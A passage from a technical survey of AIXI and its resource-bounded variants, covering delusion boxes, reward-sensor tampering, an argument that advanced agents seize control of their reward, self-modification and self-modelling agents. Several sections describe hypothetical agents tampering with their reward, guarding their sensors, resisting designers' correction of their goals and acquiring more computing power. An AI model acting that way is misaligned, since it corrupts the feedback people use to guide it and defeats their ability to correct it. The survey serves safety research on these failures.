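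$$u(h)\;=\;\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Hibbard tested the idea on paper in a world with three changing bits. The agent can see two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses, which serves as the delusion box. The bits follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value.

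An agent that keeps watching can guess the hidden bit correctly every time, because that bit equals one it saw a step earlier. If it turns on the delusion box, it has to guess from the pattern while the random changes accumulate, so its accuracy would be about 95% on the tenth step and about 66% on the hundredth. Hibbard proves that this agent leaves the box off.

The proof depends on the 1% chance. In a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned the pattern no longer needs to observe the world to predict it perfectly. Hibbard acknowledges this, and he also acknowledges that he has shown only by example that such agents avoid delusion.

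Another difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and letting the agent search its model for something that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Such a search would find very little to match in MC-AIXI's context trees, because they have no variable that stands for a person or a parcel.

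Hibbard concedes in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. He answers that a bad model causes simpler disasters before it leads to wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot themselves.

### Learning the utility function from rewards

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wanted to design an agent without requiring the designer to write a utility function. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u$ and tries to bring about states to which $u$ assigns high value.

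This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can manufacture the evidence. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that is unsure what it should want. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. Under both, a neutral position is worth 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report 1, it concludes that the second function is the true one, since only that function gives a lost position a value of 1, and that it has done well. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward learner does.

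They therefore restrict its actions by comparing two predictions. Let $B(r\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking into account anything it has done to its sensor. Let $C(r\mid s)$ be the probability that an honest sensor would report $r$, given what the agent believes about $u$. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

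$$B(r\mid s)\;=\;C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

Losing with the fixed sensor fails this test. The agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but an honest sensor would report 1 with a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes the test and has an expected value of $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that for permitted actions the value of an action $a$ is

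$$V(a)\;=\;\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the agent's current belief in $u$. The observed reward no longer appears, so inflating it can't make an action more attractive.

They also ran a small computer test with five inner states and four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward learner always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, and in most versions of the test these all used the accurate setting.

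The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work, although most of the interesting ways to tamper with a reward take several steps. The designer also has to make $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which requires at least a few situations in which nobody has tampered with the sensor. The restriction doesn't rule out accidental faults, since in the neutral position a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because an accurate one would also report 0.

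The list of possible utility functions may cause the most trouble. If it includes a function that values the observed reward itself, the agent can satisfy that function by tampering. Everitt and Hutter note that such a function is consistent with every reward the agent receives, whether or not the sensor is accurate.

### No observation can settle what the reward meant

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) generalize this difficulty in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send a reward because they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. One possible answer is that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute it.

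Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent that maximises it. In the past, the agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image. To find out which of the two determines its reward, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then remember receiving a reward of 1, whatever the box displayed, and will concentrate on the camera from then on.

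Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent thinks the two explanations equally likely. Putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera has an expected reward of $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.6=0.8$, compared with 0.6 for leaving the camera alone. Even an agent that was 99% sure that the number on the box determines the reward would expect 0.604 from using the paper. Only an expected loss of reward from the experiment, such as punishment by a supervisor, would stop the agent from trying it.

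The argument assumes that the agent is advanced enough to think of the experiment, can carry it out without risking much reward, and lacks strong built-in convictions about what its reward refers to. Cohen and Hutter think each assumption is plausible. They add that the agent would then protect its camera with all the energy it could get, which resembles the mortal reward learner guarding its code.

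Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about several proposed solutions, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer a person's goals from what the person does. By their argument, whether Everitt and Hutter's agent tries to control its reward signal depends entirely on its initial beliefs. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a function that values the observed reward might start with so little probability that it never affects a decision. But experience can never provide evidence against that function, so the designer has to make its probability small enough before the agent receives its first reward.

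## Whether resource bounds make the problems better or worse

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent takes control of its reward only if it is advanced enough to think of the experiment with the sheet of paper. Limits on time and memory can therefore make AIXItl and MC-AIXI safer than AIXI in some cases, but they also remove abilities that AIXI has, and the hardware brings problems of its own. AIXItl is too slow to test, and the published tests of MC-AIXI leave out death, heat and damage to the computer. Most of the comparisons with AIXI are therefore deductions from the two algorithms, not experimental results or published theorems.

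### A world that contains a copy of the agent

The universal mixture ξ leaves out worlds that contain AIXI, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, but includes worlds with an exact copy of AIXItl. These worlds need not have tiny weights, because AIXItl's code is very short.

AIXItl takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps in each cycle, but its code is short. Rob B treats this number of steps as a size, arguing that AIXItl can't form hypotheses larger than $t\,l$ and that another AIXItl would have a size of about $t\cdot 2^l$. A copy of AIXItl would run slowly, but ξ has no time limit that would exclude it.

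The slowness matters for the bounded mixture, which excludes any world that needs more than $t$ steps. It also keeps AIXItl's policy programs from simulating a copy step by step. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because it slows the copy by the same factor. The policy programs could still reason about a copy without running it. Hutter points out that a proof can establish a high lower bound on a program's value without executing the slow environment programs that contribute most to that value.

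MC-AIXI's context trees generally can't exactly describe a world that contains another MC-AIXI, because each tree predicts from a fixed number of recent bits, while that agent's choices depend on counts from its whole history.

Even if AIXItl's world contains a copy of it, the agent may not recognise the copy as itself. Rob B argues that two identical AIXI agents could not fully understand each other, or directly infer anything about their own computations from each other's. The claim about understanding is too strong for AIXItl, but a version of the prisoner's dilemma supports the claim about inference.

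Suppose two identical machines run AIXItl, receive the same percepts and play a single round. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both exploit. If only one exploits, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose also that nearly all the weight in ξ lies on a program that describes this game, including the copy. Ignoring that weight, which is the same for every option, a policy program that exploits can validly claim 1, because it earns at least that much whatever the copy does. One that cooperates can validly claim only 0. Predicting the copy's move wouldn't change the result, because exploiting earns 1 more against either move. Both machines therefore exploit and earn 1 each.

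An agent that treated the copy's decision as its own would compare 2 with 1 and cooperate. AIXItl can't make this comparison because the value formula holds the copy's move fixed while it varies the agent's action. Self-inclusion is less of a problem for AIXItl than for AIXI, and no less of a problem for MC-AIXI, but both keep AIXI's Cartesian boundary.

### Death without missing probability

The probability missing from AIXI's beliefs can represent the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter describe the usual way to remove this gap, which is to divide each probability by the sum of all of them. In the earlier example, this raises the percept probabilities from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375, and removes the 0.2 chance of death.

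MC-AIXI never has such a gap, so it can't represent death this way. It could instead expect a reward of zero forever, but nothing in a context tree particularly favors that prediction. Suppose the reward is a single bit, and the percepts after an anvil falls on the agent would be unlike any in its history. The deepest leaves for those percepts are empty, and an empty leaf assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 1. The shallower parts of the tree pull the prediction toward the agent's past average reward, so the model's initial prediction is somewhere between that average and 1/2.

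A robot that usually earns 0.2 per step would expect dropping the anvil to increase its reward, while one that usually earns 0.9 would probably leave the anvil alone, but only because it has been doing well. Neither prediction takes into account the damage an anvil does to a processor. AIXI at least has hypotheses that connect films of crushed machines to a future without reward, even if people disagree about how much weight those hypotheses would gain.

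Subtracting a constant from every reward can make death the best available outcome for AIXI. MC-AIXI is protected from this problem because it always expects another percept.

AIXItl keeps the environment programs that stop, because it evaluates its policy programs using ξ. It also handles negative rewards badly, because it sets a policy program's claimed value to 0 when the program runs out of time. If all rewards are negative, every valid claimed value is below 0, so AIXItl selects the program that failed to finish and takes an arbitrary action. Martin and colleagues' suggestion of using negative rewards as a safety measure would therefore make AIXItl erratic rather than reliably suicidal. The resource limits don't change how AIXItl treats death when rewards are never negative, but they make MC-AIXI's treatment of death worse.

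### A planner too weak to find the box

AIXI evaluates every plan within its horizon, so it can't overlook a delusion box that its hypotheses describe. MC-AIXI's planner samples a small number of futures and might miss the box.

Aslanides measured how the same planner's performance depends on the number of simulations. He gave the agent complete knowledge of a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, which dispensed a reward 75% of the time. With very few simulations per decision, the agent never found the dispenser. Its average reward approached the optimum as the number of simulations grew, and Aslanides considered 400 a realistic minimum. An agent that had to learn the maze would need more, because uncertainty about the maze adds randomness to every simulated future. The planner also wasted simulations on plans such as stepping left and right repeatedly, because it could not detect that these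 moves cancel out.

Changing the planning horizon made little difference in the maze, since a longer horizon helps only if the number of simulations grows exponentially with it. A horizon of two steps was often enough for an agent unsure of the dispenser's location, because it could move toward whichever neighbouring tile looked promising.

In a second environment, one action gave an immediate reward of 4, while repeating the other gave nothing until the sixth cycle and then 1,000, an average of about 167 per cycle. The agent learned to repeat the second action only when its horizon was at least six cycles. Even with a long enough horizon, success depended on the constant $C$ in the planner's scoring rule, which controls how readily the planner tries neglected actions. The agent missed the large reward when $C$ was 0.01, performed almost perfectly when it was between 0.05 and 0.5, and found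 the reward unreliably when it was 1 or more.

These experiments involved ordinary rewards, but a delusion box poses the same search problem. AIXIjs has five actions, so there are $5^6=15{,}625$ plans of six steps and $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ plans of ten. Suppose the horizon just reaches the box and each of the 600 simulations per decision is a random plan. The agent stays at the same distance, and nothing along the way hints at the box. Its chances of finding it are then:

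| Location of the box | Chance per simulation | Chance in one decision | Chance in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps away, one route | 1 in 15,625 | 3.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten steps away, one route | 1 in 9,765,625 | 0.006% | 1.2% |
| Ten steps away on an open floor, 252 routes | 1 in 38,753 | 1.5% | 95% |

A weak planner can miss a distant box, but this protection doesn't last if the agent gets many chances to find it. Running more simulations, or wasting fewer of them, weakens the protection further. A short horizon protects the agent completely only while the box remains beyond that horizon. In the blue-tile demonstration, the agent lost this protection as soon as it wandered within six steps of the tile.

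Once a weak planner finds the box in a simulation, it may overvalue setting the box to 1 relative to sorting parcels. MC-AIXI's random playouts underestimate the reward from sorting because random arm movements sort few parcels, but after the agent has set the box to 1, the same movements earn the full reward. With more simulations, MC-AIXI replaces more of the random actions with carefully chosen ones, and its estimate for sorting improves.

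AIXItl can make a similar mistake. Suppose sorting parcels honestly earns 9 points over ten steps, while setting up the box takes two steps and then earns 1 point in each of the other eight. AIXI would sort parcels. But a policy program that sorts parcels has to work out how they will arrive, and it may justify a claim of only 5 points within its time limit. A program that uses the box only has to show that the box will report 1, so it can claim 8 points, and AIXItl follows it.

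Limits on planning therefore reduce the problem when the box is hard to find, but they can worsen it when the box is easy to find and honest work is hard to evaluate.

### Computation as a physical cost

AIXI has no hardware, so its computation uses no resources. AIXItl and MC-AIXI would take time and energy to run and would produce heat. In Soares's HeatingUp game, AIXItl loses because it can't compute less, but the same limitation can cause harm even without an opponent.

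A robot running MC-AIXI on a battery that holds 1,000 units of energy might use 1 unit for each movement and 0.01 for each simulation. With 600 simulations per decision, it uses 7 units per step and lasts 142 steps. With 100, it uses 2 units per step and lasts 500. If it earns 1 point per step with 600 simulations and 0.8 with 100, because it plans less well, it collects 142 points in the first case and 400 in the second. The robot can learn from its battery gauge how quickly the charge falls, but it has no action that makes it run fewer simulations.

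A designer could let each action include both a movement and the number of simulations for the next decision. The context trees could then learn that fewer simulations save energy, but not that fewer simulations lead to worse movements, because the trees take every movement as given. The current search chooses the later movements in the simulated futures, so shortening the next search does not appear to make those movements worse. The robot would therefore tend to choose the minimum number of simulations, even if 100 were best.

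AIXItl would have a similar problem if an action could shorten its next search. The value formula assumes that one policy program chooses all the later actions, so it would leave out the loss from selecting a program less carefully in that search. Both agents are worse off than AIXI in accounting for the resources that computation uses.

### Mistakes that look like tampering

Wyeth's recomputing version of AIXI detects tampering by comparing the actions carried out with those it would have chosen. AIXI makes no mistakes, so any difference comes from outside. In a bounded agent, the difference might come from the agent's own mistake.

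Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and picks the worse one 20% of the time. An engineer then installs a faster processor, which reduces the error rate to 2%. If the agent recomputes 1,000 of its earlier decisions on the new processor, and the old and new errors are independent, it will disagree with about 212 of them. In about 196 of these, the earlier choice was wrong, and in the other 16, the recomputation is wrong. An agent that attributes every disagreement to interference would conclude that something had corrupted about a fifth of its actions.

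If the agent also recomputes decisions it made after the upgrade, the disagreements fall to about 4%. The agent could conclude that faster processors prevent corruption and try to obtain more of them. Wyeth raised this possibility for some kinds of approximation but could not prove it, because the approximations' choices might not converge smoothly as computing power increases.

The incentive depends on a change in processing speed. If the agent had always used the slower processor, it would still disagree with about 32% of its past choices, but it would have no upgrade to associate with an improvement. If it saved its original choices or replayed them exactly, it would find no disagreements. MC-AIXI as published accepts its recorded actions, so it doesn't associate an upgrade with an improvement either.

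An agent that sought computing power for this reason would be right that it reduces mistakes but wrong about their cause. It is harder to say how the agent would evaluate a more capable successor. Wyeth and Hutter say this is unclear even for reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses can include itself, because that agent also has unlimited computing power. Resource limits make tampering harder to recognise, because the agent can no longer be certain that a changed action came from outside.

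### Small errors and self-modification

A bounded agent might make a mistake that changes its own program. Comparing it with an unbounded agent helps show how much of this danger comes from the resource limits.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) splits each action into an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy that will act next. It calls an agent "ignorant" if the agent values its plans as though its present policy will choose every later action. Agents with a Cartesian boundary are usually ignorant in this sense, and so are AIXI, AIXItl and MC-AIXI, because they assume a fixed policy.

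Suppose a robot's present program earns 1 point per step, and at each step the robot may replace it with a useless one. If the robot wrongly expects its present program to choose all its later actions either way, it values both options equally. If it broke the tie with a fair coin, its original program would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten such choices. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the two values would still be equal when calculated exactly.

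Everitt and colleagues also define a "realistic" agent, which predicts what the new policy would do and judges the results by its current goals. They proved that such an agent makes only harmless modifications if it starts with an optimal policy. It would still resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals, and it might remove its own exploration, since random exploration usually lowers expected reward.

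This guarantee depends on perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose first choice, including its choice of successor, may cost up to $\varepsilon$ in discounted value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies their value by $\gamma$. By step $t$, the expected loss from that step onwards can reach

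$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to harm in the distant future. A loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards reduces the value at the start by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so the agent can accept a successor that will eventually behave terribly and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan.

With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent can earn at most 100. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the possible loss is 0.27 at step 101 and about 15 at step 501. From step 689 onwards, the agent could lose everything. With stronger discounting, total loss becomes possible sooner. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent can earn at most 10 and could lose all of it by step 45.

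Tětek and colleagues found that imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. For $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that chooses perfectly but assigns probabilities that can be wrong by up to 0.001 loses at most about 18 out of 100. This limit is large, but it stays the same at every step because the agent keeps acting on the same nearly correct beliefs and has no reason to choose a successor that looks worse by them.

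MC-AIXI's context trees can be wrong about the world, and its planner can choose badly even when the trees are right. If a designer made MC-AIXI realistic about self-modification, planning errors could be more dangerous over a long period than equally small errors in its model.

These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every bounded agent would deteriorate so badly. In their model, the agent can rewrite itself without restriction and people have no chance to correct it. The model also keeps the Cartesian boundary, because it treats self-modification as a special kind of action with no direct effect on the environment. A real computer could also change through a fault, without the agent choosing to modify itself. Resource limits make the problem of self-modification worse for realistic agents but leave it unchanged for the ignorant agents.

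### An agent computed by its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an environment and places the agent inside it. The big world hypothesis is that the world is too large for any agent to learn completely, so an agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution.

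Their environment can run any algorithm, and each small part of it changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the rest store its internal state. The environment's rule carries out the agent's computation, so no separate machine runs the agent.

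In this setting, Lewandowski and colleagues recover something close to the Cartesian boundary. They proved that if, over a certain number of steps, anything outside can influence the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent behaves exactly like a policy interacting with a separate, partly hidden environment. An embedded agent can therefore have a real boundary, but only while that condition holds. A pattern that reached the internal cells without passing through the input cells would violate it, much as an anvil or a memory fault would violate the percepts-only assumption.

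An agent with ten two-coloured internal cells has at most 1,024 internal states, so it cannot handle some sequences of inputs and outputs. Adding cells raises this limit but does not remove it, because the environment can always hold more than the agent does. AIXI has no such limit, but it is uncomputable and therefore cannot exist in this world.

Lewandowski and colleagues give their agent an unusual goal, which they call *interactivity*. If $b_{\text{past}}$ and $b_{\text{future}}$ are stretches of the agent's inputs and outputs, then

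$$\text{interactivity}=K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the future stretch. In the second term, the program is also given the past as input. The value is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. They proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. For a practical version of interactivity based on prediction errors, they also proved that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could do.

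The experiments tested that version with neural networks that observed only their own actions. A deep network without the usual nonlinear steps between its layers maintained its interactivity, and larger versions did better, but the interactivity of a standard nonlinear network collapsed. The experiments were about continual learning and put the agents in no physical danger, so they provide no direct evidence about anvils or heat.

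MC-AIXI seems poorly suited to an agent that must keep adapting, because its leaves give old and new observations equal weight. If a leaf has seen 1,000 rewards of 1 and damage then changes them all to 0, it needs another 1,000 observations before its estimated probability of a 1 falls to 1/2. Other leaves may respond sooner if the damage changes the recent percepts. AIXI could quickly shift its weight to a program that describes the change. Limited memory and a fixed counting method therefore make it harder to learn about damage in a world that keeps changing.

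### The case for better approximations

On the opposing view, these faults come from crude approximations, and better ones will share AIXI's strengths. Hutter argues that if any computer program can outperform people, AIXItl can too, apart from an enormous constant factor in its running time. Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and use its theory to help describe systems that become more capable than people.

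More computing power alone would bring AIXItl toward that endpoint very slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If all that growth went into AIXItl's search, each year would add a little over three bits to the length limit $l$. A decade would raise it from 20 bits to 53, less than seven characters of text. An exhaustive planner with five actions would likewise gain only about 14 steps of planning in ten years.

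But MC-AIXI's results in small games show that an approximation can gain some of AIXI's abilities with a manageable amount of computation if it uses a cleverer method than exhaustive search. A richer model could learn from films of broken machines. A better planner would make fewer mistakes that look like tampering and rely less on random playouts that undervalue honest work.

The same planner would also find a distant delusion box more often, and an agent that still maximised the number it received would use it. Greater efficiency could reduce the heat from each decision, but if the designer used the savings to run more simulations, the processor would stay just as hot. The agent would still have no action that let it think less to cool the processor.

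## Versions of AIXI that model their own actions

Better approximations of AIXI still treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside the world, so several researchers have changed the definition of the agent, usually by making it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Their proposals differ in which of the five boundary assumptions they give up, and few come close to a runnable program.

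### One distribution for actions and percepts

AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict percepts but not actions. The obvious change is to predict the whole history with one distribution, so that each program has to account for both percepts and actions. Hutter listed this idea among the open questions in his early work, and Wyeth and Hutter analysed it in 2025 under the name *joint AIXI*.

Let $\nu_i$ be a program's distribution over complete histories, including the actions. Let $w_i$ be its initial weight and $\xi_U$ the weighted sum of all such distributions. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

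$$\xi^{U}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Under the second formula, a hypothesis such as "this machine's circuits cause these actions" can gain weight by predicting the actions, which it could not do in AIXI. Joint AIXI therefore drops the actions-only assumption. It keeps the other four, because it still plans with AIXI's alternating sums and maximums, treats its record as accurate, adds up the rewards it receives and computes outside the world.

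These weights can make very simple predictions fail. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1 and its reward is always the number it picked. AIXI's mixture learns this quickly, whatever the agent does. But Wyeth and Hutter used a theorem about sequence prediction to show that, for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct reward is below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps.

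Two programs show how actions can distort the weights. Copy treats the actions as coin flips and copies each one into the reward. Stop predicts the first ten actions correctly and copies the first nine, but produces no tenth reward. If Stop is ten bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of Copy's weight. In AIXI's mixture that ratio doesn't change, since both programs predict the first nine rewards perfectly. In the joint mixture, each action halves Copy's weight relative to Stop's. After the tenth action the two weights are equal, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to receiving no further percept. Listing ten binary actions takes about ten bits, so programs like Stop always end up with weights not far below Copy's. An adversary who chooses the actions can look for moments when such a program is unusually short.

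Wyeth and Hutter also studied the mixture after normalisation, which removes its missing probability. They showed that the normalised mixture's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. This includes the copying environment with the actions that cause the original mixture's lasting errors. Those errors must therefore consist of missing probability, since the original mixture gives almost no probability to the wrong reward. If missing probability stands for death, as Martin and colleagues propose, those actions would make joint AIXI repeatedly expect to die in an environment that cannot harm it.

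Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary because the agent's choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so no standard theorem guarantees that it will learn to predict them. But an agent that wants reward in the copying environment should pick 1 each time. That sequence is trivial to compute, so if the agent settles on it, Solomonoff's ordinary theorem ensures good predictions. The positive theorem doesn't rule out an agent that predicts its actual history perfectly but misjudges the actions it never tries. It also gives no rate of learning, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with chance events.

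They also describe a compromise that first turns each joint program into an environment and then updates its weight based only on how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does. However, programs again get no extra weight for explaining the actions. Both versions are uncomputable.

### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

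AIXI plans from scratch at every step. Game-playing systems such as MuZero instead train a network to predict the moves their search finds, which makes later searches more efficient. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) takes this idea further with Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces planning with predictions of its own behaviour.

Self-AIXI has one mixture, ξ, over environments and another, ζ, over policies that might describe what it does. It chooses

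$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\; Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a_t$ now and ζ supplies every later action. The chosen action is at least as good as ζ's average choice. ζ then learns from it, so the next prediction includes the improvement.

Self-AIXI largely drops the fixed-policy assumption, because it doesn't assume that a perfect maximiser will choose its later actions. It keeps the actions-only assumption by treating policy and environment as independent. Actions change only the weights in ζ, and percepts change only the weights in ξ.

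Self-AIXI is uncomputable with universal mixtures, but a version that uses context trees and random simulation runs on an ordinary computer. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, this version beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" argues that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's if Self-AIXI is among the policies in its own mixture and is "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits how far the agent can misjudge the results of actions it isn't taking. Wyeth objects that this condition nearly assumes the conclusion, which makes the result weaker than it first appeared, and gives an example called "sink or swim".

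Suppose an agent on an island can easily swim to a better one, but once in the water it can also let itself sink. Staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to swimming once it is in the water. If it puts that probability at 0.4, jumping is worth 4, so it stays on the island and never learns that it would have swum.

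Meulemans and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. In 2026, Kim and Lee replaced the doubtful condition for convergence with random exploration and proved that the resulting agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal. For example, an islander that stays ashore because it doubts it would swim would eventually jump in by chance, swim, and learn that it can rely on itself to do so.

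If the agent could drop an anvil on itself, this exploration would carry the same danger as MC-AIXI's, because the agent would sooner or later drop it by chance. Long-run optimality is usually defined by comparing an agent with the best policy from its current situation. By that standard, an agent that has destroyed itself does as well as possible, because no policy could do better from there. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting stricter standards of this kind "die with certainty".

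### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself, because its choices are harder to compute than the hypotheses are. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) closes this gap by making the hypotheses more powerful, giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*.

A query to the oracle consists of a machine, an input, a possible output and a fraction $p$. The oracle reports whether the machine produces that output with probability above $p$. The machine may query the same oracle, which can lead to a paradox. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives the example of a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will output A with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. The machine always outputs B if the oracle always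 answers yes, and always outputs A if the oracle always answers no, so either answer is false.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. Here it tosses a fair coin, so the machine outputs A half the time. This makes the true probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

With such an oracle, the agent enters its own hypothesis class in four steps:

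1. The hypotheses are programs that may use random numbers and consult the oracle.
2. A program can find the probability of any percept under any hypothesis by asking whether it exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. It can therefore calculate the whole mixture to any precision.
3. To choose between actions worth 0.7 and 0.4, the agent describes a machine that outputs A with probability $(1+0.7-0.4)/2=0.65$, and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer reveals which action is better. If the two are equally good, the oracle answers at random and either action will do.
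4. The agent is now a program that consults the oracle, so the list in step 1 includes worlds that contain it.

AIXI has no counterpart to step 3, since it can't always establish that two actions are equally good.

The resulting agent, *reflective AIXI*, can learn to predict others like itself. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) describes a related result, that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their random choices come from the oracle's random answers. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) extended the convergence to equilibrium to players who don't know the rules. Each player repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random,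 favoring likelier ones, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while.

Reflective AIXI adds hypotheses without giving up any of the five assumptions. Its own actions are still inputs to the world.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program's guesses at their answers eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter value this because it gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that someone can stop at any time for its current best guess, which Leike and Hutter ruled out for one standard version of AIXI. But nobody can tell when a guess has become final, and no limit applies to the wait. The ideal agent also has unlimited computing power, so its definition gives no guidance on saving energy or cooling a processor. (Hibbard's self-modelling agents in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* are an attempt at part of this problem, how an agent should value extra computing resources.)

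*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a weaker kind of oracle that answers questions only about machines that finish quickly. These oracles are computable and could probably support a reflective AIXItl, but the paper does not construct one.

### Predicting misbehaviour

Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* combines joint AIXI with reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses consult a reflective oracle and predict actions and percepts jointly. Like Self-AIXI, the agent looks only one action ahead. Its hypotheses can represent its own choices, so the usual guarantees about prediction apply. Self-reflective AIXI drops both the fixed-policy and the actions-only assumptions.

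Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in the hot rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a hot room earns 3 points if the robot behaves properly and loses 5 if it doesn't, while cleaning a cool room always earns 1. If the robot misbehaves on half its visits to hot rooms, it averages −1 point per visit. An AIXI that takes its recorded actions as given still expects 3 points per visit, because it plans to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own misbehaviour from the record and chooses the cool room.

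It does worse than the recomputing version of AIXI when a device reverses its choices. If the robot wants to turn right, it chooses right but turns left. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants when it has control.

Self-reflective AIXI can also get stuck on the island. Planning a whole sequence of actions would let it trust itself to swim, but would stop it from foreseeing that radiation might make it misbehave. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, then marked it as broken after finding an error in the proof. He also found that when self-reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI both use a reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

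### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded universal predictive intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, presents the most developed framework of this kind. Its hypotheses are universes, each containing the agent along with everything else. They include every computable universe and, through a construction that builds on reflective oracles, universes that contain the agent itself.

Meulemans and colleagues mainly study how agents learn to deal with one another. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the program can describe both. An agent that gives more weight to shorter programs therefore expects some resemblance between itself and its surroundings before it has seen any evidence. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, under this weighting, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about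 each other.

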